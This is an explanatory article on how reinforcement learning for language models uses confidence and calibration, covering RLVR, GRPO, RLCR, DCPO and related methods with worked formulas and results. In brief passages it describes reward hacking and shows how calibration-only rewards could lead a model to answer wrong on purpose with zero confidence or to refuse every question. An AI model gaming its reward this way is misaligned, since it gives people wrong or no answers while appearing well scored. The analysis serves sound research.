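# How reinforcement learning methods for language models use confidence and uncertainty

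## Confidence, calibration and the three questions that sort the methods

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they did not. Since 2024, many researchers have added a measure of how sure the model is to this second stage. In some methods, the model learns to attach a number to its answer, such as 80%, and earns reward when the number is accurate. In others, the measure only affects which outputs the training reinforces, and users never see it. Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "confidence" and "uncertainty", so two teams that both report better confidence may have measured quite different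 things.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Training starts from a prompt x, say a maths problem. The model, which this literature calls the policy and writes π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable weights), produces an output y, usually a stretch of written reasoning followed by a final answer. A reward function assigns the output a number r(x, y), and an algorithm then shifts the weights so as to raise the expected reward:

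maximize over θ: E[ r(x, y) ], with x from the training problems and y from π_θ(· | x)

Many versions subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model, so that training for reward does not make its output stray too far from ordinary text.

The source of r varies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. The reward model's score serves as r. A reward model can grade tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a letter of condolence. But its score only estimates human judgement, and a policy under training can find outputs that score high without being good, a failure called reward hacking.

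*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train an open language model after pretraining, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. This function gives a fixed positive reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer in maths and runs a test suite in programming. *DéjàQ* (2026) defines the reward as 0 or 1, which is the usual choice. The verifier usually checks only the final answer, but designers can also reward parts of the reasoning that a program can verify, as *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes.

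Much of the work on confidence runs on one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to a paper called DeepSeekMath. An algorithm has to decide whether a reward is good or bad news, and for that it needs a baseline. Older algorithms trained a separate network, the critic, to predict the reward, and the critic was typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the rest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage of answer i, the quantity that sets how hard the update pushes that answer up or down:

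A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no learning signal.

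### Calibration and how to measure it

A model that gives each answer a probability of being right is calibrated if those probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with a weather forecaster, an example borrowed from the statistician Dawid. A minimal condition is that the average forecast equals the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter condition is that, for every probability t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast was t. An overconfident model fails the minimal condition because its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct.

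Three measures recur throughout the field, and ten answers are enough to compute all of them. Say a model used only three confidence levels, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points too high |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 points too low |

Average confidence is 70% and accuracy 60%, so the model is overconfident by 10 points.

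*Expected calibration error (ECE)* sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Ten equal bins is a common choice, and only three contain answers here. The result is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18, or 18 points. This is more than the 10 points of overconfidence because ECE adds the gap for the underconfident 30% group instead of subtracting it.

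The *Brier score* skips the bins. For each answer it takes the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. The four answers at 90% add up to 0.84, the four at 70% to 1.16 and the two at 30% to 0.58, which makes 2.58 in all and an average of 0.258. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected score is

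p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on q, and the first vanishes only at q = p.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half a pair. The table gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs and a count of 15, so AUROC is 15/24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it at 0.625 but raise ECE to 0.25.

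A model that gives the same ten answers but states 60% for each has an ECE of zero, because all ten land in one bin where confidence and accuracy agree exactly. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, and a user couldn't tell from the confidences which answers to double-check. Yet its Brier score is 0.24, better than the 0.258 of the more informative model in the table, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the table's 90%, 70% and 30% with the frequencies observed in each group (75%, 50% and 50%) lowers the Brier score to 0.225 and ECE to zero, while AUROC stays at 0.625. The informative model therefore lost 0.033 through badly scaled numbers, more than the 0.015 it gained over the constant model by separating good answers from bad. A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a method has taught a model to tell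 what it has right from what it has wrong, so it should be reported with AUROC.

### Four things called confidence

The computation above works for any number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer, and researchers have used at least four kinds.

*Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is confidence the model expresses in its output text, such as "80%" or "I am fairly sure". It usually follows the answer, though Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning where a step looked unreliable.

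*Answer-token probability* is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. This score doesn't have to appear in the text the model writes.

*Agreement among samples* requires asking the same question several times and seeing how often the answers coincide.

A *classifier's estimate* comes from a predictor that is separate from the answering process. Developers train the predictor on questions, the model's answers and labels marking each answer right or wrong. It can be a second language model or a probe, which is a simple linear formula applied to the first model's internal activations.

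*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three of the four on one model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained with RLVR on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and it answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37, about what it would have scored by stating 100% every time. The answer-token probabilities ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.72, but their ECE was 0.36. A separately trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.07, and a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10. For the same model and questions, then, the confidence estimates ranged from useless to respectable depending on how they were obtained. Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities to the written reasoning. The model has usually settled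 on an answer before it reaches the answer line, they argue, so the tokens there are near certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. The classifier is better calibrated, but it requires training and running a second large model.

Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice, judge whether the two responses were consistent, and abstain if they were not. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this reduced the share of correct answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61% and the share of wrong answers from about 28% to 9% (the wrong-answer shares are calculated from the reported scores). Disagreement between two samples is evidently a good sign of error. But agreement measures only repeatability, so this method misses errors that a model makes consistently.

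### Not knowing, and nothing to know

A model may be only 70% confident because it lacks knowledge or because the outcome is random. The statistical literature calls the first *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and the second *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself. Uncertainty about an obscure person's birthday is epistemic, because there is a fixed answer that the model may not have learned. Uncertainty about whether a coin will land heads is aleatoric, and no amount of study will reduce it. Reward models can have both kinds, since two people may truly prefer different answers, which makes the labels noisy, and the reward model may have seen too few answers of that kind.

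For most questions with a verifier, all the uncertainty is epistemic. Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that once the model has written its answer, the result of the check is fixed, so the objective probability of being right is either 0 or 1. A stated 70% reflects the predictor's limited information or computing time. Calibration pools such cases, so it is a property of a set of answers and never of a single one. It also doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. A forecaster that states 50% confidence in its guesses about coin tosses and people's birthdays, and gets half of each right, is calibrated on both, though it could improve only on the birthdays by learning more.

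The terms do not always carry these meanings in papers on training. Guo and colleagues call a mistake epistemic if the model gave it more than 50% confidence and aleatoric if the model gave it 50% or less, and they report that calibration training cut the epistemic share of mistakes from 92.4% to 34.9%. In the standard sense this would be a strange result, since adjusting a model's confidence cannot turn missing knowledge into chance. What their labels track is whether the model was sure when it was wrong. (To complicate matters, they had a language model do the sorting from the reasoning text, with instructions to ignore the confidence value.)

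### Why a 1/0 reward pays for guessing

The standard RLVR reward favors guessing over admitting uncertainty, a problem that much of this research tries to fix. If a model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns an expected reward of 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Writing "I don't know" earns 0 because it contains no correct answer, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

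Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this for test scoring. They assume that the grader gives only 1 or 0, that abstentions always get 0, and that at least one possible response is correct. Whatever the test-taker believes, some answer then has a positive chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response. The same effect appears in real test scores. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors. When the team asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong answer and none expressed doubt.

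During training, the incentive acts directly on the weights, and GRPO's comparison within the group can strengthen it. Suppose eight attempts at an obscure question contain one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions of ignorance. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven all get −0.38, so the update makes admissions of ignorance less likely, just as it does wrong guesses. A penalty for wrong answers would change this by making abstention the better choice when p is below some threshold.

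Damani and colleagues write that the binary reward "incentivizes overconfident guessing". The arithmetic of the reward supports this for guessing, but not for stated confidence. The reward depends only on the model's answer and the reference answer, so a model that states 99% confidence receives the same reward as it would have for stating 55%. The model therefore has no incentive to report doubt or to hide it. Its stated confidence can drift during training, and the direction has to be measured.

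### Three questions for any method

Once the number enters the reward, or the model's uncertainty replaces the reward altogether, the methods multiply quickly. Three questions separate them.

*Which signal does the method use?* Some methods use a confidence number that the model states. RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, does this and adds a Brier term to the 1/0 reward. Other methods use a penalty on overconfidence, a written self-assessment, the entropy of the model's output distribution (how spread out the probability is), or the uncertainty of a reward model.

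*When is the signal used?* RLCR uses it during training to update the model's weights, while confidence-weighted voting uses it when a trained model answers, to decide how much each sampled answer counts.

*What checks the signal against the truth?* In RLCR's HotpotQA experiments, high confidence counts as deserved if the model's answer matches a reference answer in a string comparison. A method that rewards the model only for being confident has no check outside the model.

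*From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), instead sorts methods by how they use uncertainty. In the older, passive use, a system finishes its answer and the answer is then scored. In the active use, uncertainty triggers an action. They argue that passive use no longer suffices because a score at the end comes too late to guide which step a reasoning model should return to, or whether an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) should run a search before committing itself. The survey follows the shift from passive to active use in reasoning, agents, and reinforcement learning with reward models. For each domain, it tabulates methods by their signal and the mechanism through which the signal acts. For example, it lists one agent method with "semantic entropy", a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, as its signal and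 a threshold for calling a tool as its mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues answer the question about signals thoroughly and the question about timing in part. They separate training from use when they discuss reasoning and tool calls. However, they define an active signal as one that intervenes while the model is generating, which fits their third domain poorly because a reward changes the weights before anyone uses the model.

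The tables have no column for what checks the signal. In the table on reinforcement learning, reward models that express uncertainty about human preferences appear a few rows above a method that maximizes the policy's own confidence. The reward models learned, if imperfectly, from people's labels, while the confidence-maximizing method rewards a model for being sure, even when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that miscalibrated confidence can reinforce errors and list the signal's reliability first among their open problems, but the tables don't show which rows the warning applies to. Their survey also leaves confidence calibration to other surveys, which is reasonable for one paper but leaves out the methods with the most direct check, including RLCR, which score a stated confidence against whether the answer was right.

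## Stated confidence scored against correctness

The most direct check on a model's confidence is to have it state a number, mark its answer right or wrong, and set the reward by how well the two agree. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) does this with one formula. Damani and colleagues prompt the model to write four labelled blocks in order: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the reference answer. Call the result c, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The output then earns

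R = c − (q − c)²

The term c is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the squared term subtracted from it is the Brier score of the stated confidence q. A correct answer therefore receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q². These rewards are +1 and −1 at full confidence, and both are 0 at zero confidence.

GRPO makes every token of an above-average output more likely, whether it belongs to the reasoning, the answer or the stated confidence. Training started from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and omitted the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

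### Why honest numbers and right answers both pay

It isn't obvious that this reward is safe. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0%, and collect a perfect Brier score. To see why that doesn't pay, suppose an answer is right with probability p. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If a model states confidence q and its true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 1 earns 0.40, and stating 0.5 earns 0.45.

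The reward still favors accuracy because the expected reward under honest reporting, p², increases with p. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, while one with a 50% chance has an expected reward of 0.25. The deliberately wrong answer gets 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honestly reported answer that has some chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the best confidence to state for any answer is its true probability of being right, and that among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

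RLCR gives the model less incentive to answer correctly when its stated confidence q is low. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q², so the difference is 2q. That difference is 1.8 at q = 0.9 and 0.1 at q = 0.05, whereas under RLVR it is always 1.

The theorem also describes the behavior that the reward favors, and training may not produce that behavior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as creating an incentive for calibration without guaranteeing it, and recommends measuring calibration separately on held-out data.

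### RLCR against RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The team removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 maths problems. The table gives results for stated confidence. The "other domains" rows average results over six datasets, from trivia to graduate-level science, that the HotpotQA-trained models were not trained on.

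| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Other domains | Base | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Base | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On maths, it cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Its AUROC of nearly 0.70 on both shows that it did not reduce ECE by stating the same confidence for every answer.

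Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. In their results, RLVR raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 on other domains but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA itself. The improvement on HotpotQA came from accuracy, which rose by 23 points while the model's stated confidence stayed close to 100%.

Outside the training domain, RLCR's own ECE of 0.21 is less than half of RLVR's but still high: the stated confidence is off by about 21 points on average. Another test points the same way. The team sampled several outputs for a question with only one right answer and added up the mean confidence attached to each distinct answer. The total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA it clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets it went above 1, which means that the model was giving substantial confidence to answers that contradict each other. (RLVR's totals were further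 off.)

In a variant of the maths run, the team fine-tuned the model before training, using 500 of its own solutions with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Maths AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08. But accuracy on other domains dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained base model's 47.8%, perhaps because the fine-tuning made the model forget other skills.

### Training the number alone

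RLCR trains the answer and its confidence together, while *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) in effect trains only the confidence. Its reward follows the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper, so the expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p of being right. But it penalizes near-certain errors much more heavily. If p = 0.7, stating 0.99 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected logarithmic reward from −0.61 to −1.39, while the expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.21 to 0.29. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence would make the reward negative infinity, so the method clips it.

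*Rewarding Doubt* trains a model to state its confidence but doesn't directly train its answers. In the formal set-up, the starting state already includes the question and the finished answer, and the model's only actions are the tokens of the confidence number. The reward therefore can't favor one answer over another, although an update to shared weights may still change later answers as a side effect. The abstract can suggest otherwise, because it presents the method as integrating calibration into the model's generative process, in contrast to methods that separate confidence from answering.

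Damani and colleagues warn that methods which reward calibration alone can lower accuracy, because a large model may learn to give wrong answers on purpose and report zero confidence in them. This risk exists when the reward is applied to the answer tokens, but not when the answer is fixed in advance. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that accuracy is still secondary in this kind of training, so a developer who wants better answers needs another stage to improve them.

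The logarithmic score would be a bad replacement for the Brier term in RLCR. If it were added to the correctness reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score higher, at 0. Damani and colleagues' theorem therefore requires a bounded scoring rule, so that a large enough reward for correctness can outweigh the scoring term.

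Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration, which carried over to unseen tasks without further training.

### When supervised training is enough

If the answer is already fixed, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained stated confidence with an ordinary supervised loss. Their model writes an answer, followed by "Confidence:" and a number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it has a probability for each of the 101 possibilities. Call these w₀ to w₁₀₀. The loss is the Brier score averaged over them:

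loss = Σ w_i (c − i/100)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is Σ w_i [(i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p)], where w_i is the probability the model assigns to the number i. Since the expected loss for each number is fixed, the model minimizes the total by putting all the probability on the number closest to 100p. A model with a two-thirds chance of being right should always write 67. ConfTuner needs only a label of right or wrong for each answer, whereas earlier supervised methods needed a target confidence to imitate, such as the model's accuracy on similar questions or its agreement across samples.

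Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA. Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average over five datasets, four of which it hadn't been trained on. Ministral-8B's ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.10 on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-7B improved far less, from 0.63 to 0.42, and its ECE on grade-school maths barely changed. RLCR reached 0.03 with a model from the same family, but the two results are hard to compare because Damani and colleagues started from the base version, Li and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned one, and their HotpotQA baselines are far apart. Still, the uneven results show that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration by itself.

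Antunes, Schmith and colleagues make the relation between the two kinds of training exact. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a small model that routes court documents by choosing among listed options, and they explain why they trained it without reinforcement learning. Suppose the model gives option a the probability p_a, samples an option, and receives the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A policy gradient multiplies each reward by the gradient of log p_a. Averaged over the samples, the update is

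Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²

The sum on the right is the Brier score over the options. On average, reinforcement learning with this reward therefore moves the model in the same direction as supervised training on the Brier score, with updates half the size. Reinforcement learning estimates this direction from samples, which adds noise, whereas the supervised loss gives it exactly. Antunes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the right method when the trainer only sees the outcome of the option chosen. For example, an office that sends a document to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department would have been right.

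The same test applies to stated confidence. Once a verifier has marked an answer wrong, the trainer can compute the score for every confidence the model could have stated. Stating 90% would have scored 0.81, and stating 10% would have scored 0.01. No exploration is needed, and ConfTuner's loss uses all 101 scores at once. Reasoning and answers do need exploration, because the verifier marks only the text that the model wrote. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adds that a verifier's mark has no derivative with respect to the model's weights, so training on it has to use the policy gradient.

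Reinforcement learning is needed to improve answers using a verifier, but it is optional for training a model to state its confidence in a finished answer. RLCR falls between these cases because its model writes an analysis before stating its confidence. Since the analysis is free text, only reinforcement learning can reward the analyses that lead to accurate confidence scores.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

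RLCR uses a single reward for both accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because, for an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy and the gradient that reduces calibration error point in opposing directions.

Their argument starts from a model's average confidence over all the outputs it might produce for a question. They assume that outputs with higher confidence are right more often. Training for accuracy moves probability toward right outputs, and since these also tend to be the confident ones, average confidence goes up. An overconfident model needs its average confidence to go down. In symbols, the inner product of the two gradients is

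−(∂ℓ/∂confidence) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

where ℓ is the calibration loss. For an overconfident model the derivative is positive, and the covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative.

This result is compatible with RLCR's theorem that there is no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Damani and colleagues compare finished policies and ask which answer and stated confidence earn the highest reward, while Ma and colleagues analyze a single small training update to a model that is still overconfident. The two goals can conflict during such an update, but at RLCR's optimum confidence equals accuracy, so the derivative in the formula is zero and the conflict disappears.

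The proposition is also weaker than the claim built on it. Ma and colleagues measure calibration as the gap between confidence and accuracy, but they treat accuracy as fixed when they differentiate the loss. A training step that raises accuracy also brings it closer to the model's inflated confidence. If both vary and the loss is the squared gap, the sign of the gradients' inner product depends on whether the variance of correctness exceeds its covariance with confidence. For example, if a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its confidence has a standard deviation of 0.03 across attempts, the variance of correctness is 0.24 and the covariance is at most 0.015. The gradients then agree, and better accuracy improves calibration, as it did when RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA.

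A more convincing reason for interference is that RLCR gives the same reward to every token in an output. Consider eight attempts at a hard problem. One is right and states a confidence of 0.1, four are wrong and state 0.1, and three are wrong and state 0.6. Their rewards are 0.19, −0.01 and −0.36. After GRPO's normalization, the right attempt has an advantage of +1.54, the wrong ones that stated 0.1 have +0.53, and the wrong ones that stated 0.6 have −1.22. Four wrong attempts therefore get a positive advantage because they stated low confidence, and the update reinforces their faulty reasoning as well. Plain RLVR would have given the right attempt an advantage of +2.65 and every wrong one −0.38.

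Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), removes this interference. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a separator, then its confidence. The tokens before the separator get an advantage computed from correctness alone, and the confidence tokens get one computed from a confidence reward. In the example, the reasoning would get an advantage of +2.65 or −0.38 regardless of the confidence stated after it.

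For the confidence reward, the team wanted a steadier target than one right-or-wrong mark, so they mixed in the share of right answers in the group:

T = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × c

confidence reward = −|q − T|

They trained Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, on maths problems and tested it on five sets: MATH-500, two years of the AIME contest and two of the AMC. These are the averages:

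| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR and slightly better calibrated. On the hardest sets, its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.62 on the 2025 AIME problems.

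The evidence that RLCR's calibration term lowers accuracy is weaker than the headline result suggests. GRPO scored 3 points lower in runs with stated confidence than in runs without it, and RLCR scored only 0.9 points below that lower figure. RLCR did better than GRPO with stated confidence on MATH-500 and both AMC sets, but worse on the AIME sets, with 32.8% accuracy against 40.0% on the 2024 problems and 24.1% against 28.3% on the 2025 ones. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the larger gap amounts to about two problems. Still, one would expect lower accuracy on hard problems if correct answers given with low confidence earn little more reward than wrong ones.

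An ablation gives better support for separating the rewards. When Ma and colleagues trained with DCPO's rewards but without the separation, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This version was much worse calibrated than RLCR, which also uses a single reward, so the result is stronger evidence that DCPO's particular rewards need to be separated than that joint training is always harmful.

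DCPO's confidence reward is based on an absolute gap, which is not a proper scoring rule. When λ is 0, the target is the correctness mark c. If the model has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns −0.42 on average and stating 1 earns −0.30, so overstating its confidence earns more. Mixing in the group's accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With λ = 0.5 and a group that is 70% right, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell whether its answer is right, it earns the most on average by stating the median target, 0.85, even though its chance of being right is 0.7. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to the right confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

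The flaw did little visible damage in the DCPO experiments. On the 2024 AIME problems, the variant with λ = 0 had a lower ECE than full DCPO, 0.170 against 0.188. A reward that pushes confidence toward 0 or 1 does little harm when the model nearly always solves a problem or nearly always fails it, and contest maths may contain many such problems. It would do more harm on questions the model answers correctly 60% or 70% of the time. Replacing the absolute gap with a squared one would fix the flaw, because the average of T is p for every λ and p would then be the best confidence to state. The separation of tokens could stay as it is.

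### Supervised tuning and RLVR on short decisions

Supervised losses and separate treatment of tokens, both discussed above, also appear in work on tasks where a model picks from a short list. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compares supervised fine-tuning with RLVR on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on content moderation, where the options are "safe" and "unsafe". It uses Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and 500 training examples per task. It measures confidence as the probability of the token that names the chosen option, so the model never states a number.

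For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, supervised tuning raised accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.6% but cut ECE from 29.9 points to 7.4. RLVR raised accuracy to 73.7% and left ECE at 24.4. RLVR was also more accurate but less well calibrated than supervised tuning with the larger models and on the moderation task. The same was true on two datasets held out of training, except with the 8-billion-parameter model, where the two methods had nearly the same ECE on one dataset and supervised tuning was slightly more accurate on the other (86.8% against 86.2%).

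The supervised models answered immediately and the RLVR models reasoned first, so the comparison varies reasoning as well as training method. Yaldiz and colleagues' follow-up experiments suggest that the reasoning inflates the probability. They sampled 64 outputs per question from the untrained models, and the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of them. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that had led to a different decision, the model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability near 1. They conclude that the token merely extracts the decision already reached in the reasoning. RLVR can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and almost none of the sampled outputs expressed doubt through the token's probability.

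Their remedy resembles DCPO. A supervised loss trains the decision token, and GRPO trains all the others. The supervised target puts full probability on the chosen option if the decision was right and spreads it evenly over all options if it was wrong. The even spread lowers the chosen option's probability without making the final choice contradict the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, this cut the smallest model's ECE to 16.0 points with no loss of accuracy compared with RLVR, though the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.7 points of accuracy.

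Some overconfidence is built into this target. If the model can't tell its right decisions from its wrong ones, the loss is lowest when the chosen option has probability p + (1 − p)/K, where p is the share of decisions that are right and K is the number of options. For a two-way decision that is right 70% of the time, that probability is 85%. Supervised tuning without reasoning had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on both training tasks at every model size, so a developer who mainly needs trustworthy probabilities for short decisions may prefer it.

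### Several answers with a confidence each

A doctor who gets a single diagnosis with 40% confidence learns little about what else the patient might have. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR so that the model writes K different answers in one output, each with its own confidence. For a patient with fever and a bloody cough, one of the paper's models gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average Brier score of the confidences.

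The new balance between the terms also keeps low confidence from cancelling the reward for being right. At the same stated confidence q, the reward for a right answer is now 1 + (2q − 1)/K higher than for a wrong one. With K = 3, the difference is still 0.67 at q = 0, where single-answer RLCR gives no difference, because each answer's calibration penalty counts for only a third as much.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3. On DDXPlus, a diagnosis dataset where several conditions can count as correct, the lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate samples from single-answer RLCR contained 0.65 and used well over twice as many tokens. The first answer in the list was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.02 for the single-answer model, but the broader list came at the expense of first-answer accuracy, which was 43% against 55%. On a programming benchmark,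 first-answer accuracy instead improved from 27% to 48%, but the ECE was still 0.37.

The method did worst on HotpotQA questions with one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. Each question has a single right answer, and the three-answer lists contained it only 27% of the time. The three confidences should therefore usually have added up to far less than 1, but the model tended to make them add up to 1. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, against 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The Brier term penalizes this tendency, and a list with calibrated confidences would have earned a higher reward. But GRPO can only reinforce lists that the model samples, and Puri and colleagues found that exploration during training didn't overcome the tendency.

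## Penalties for overconfidence and how they can be gamed

RLCR's Brier term penalizes too little confidence as much as too much. If an answer is right 60% of the time, stating 80% or 40% lowers the expected score by 0.04 compared with stating 60%. An overconfidence penalty applies only, or mainly, to unwarranted confidence. A developer may want this because a user who trusts a wrong answer often loses more than one who double-checks a right one.

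A penalty for confident wrong answers can't work alone. Suppose a wrong answer stated with confidence q receives a penalty of q² and a right answer receives none. The expected penalty is (1 − p)q², where p is the chance of being right, so a model that is less than certain minimizes it by stating 0% confidence every time. The reward must also give credit for warranted confidence, or for answering at all. If that credit is too small, training can produce a model that refuses every question or gets answers wrong on purpose.

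### Reward models that prefer high numbers

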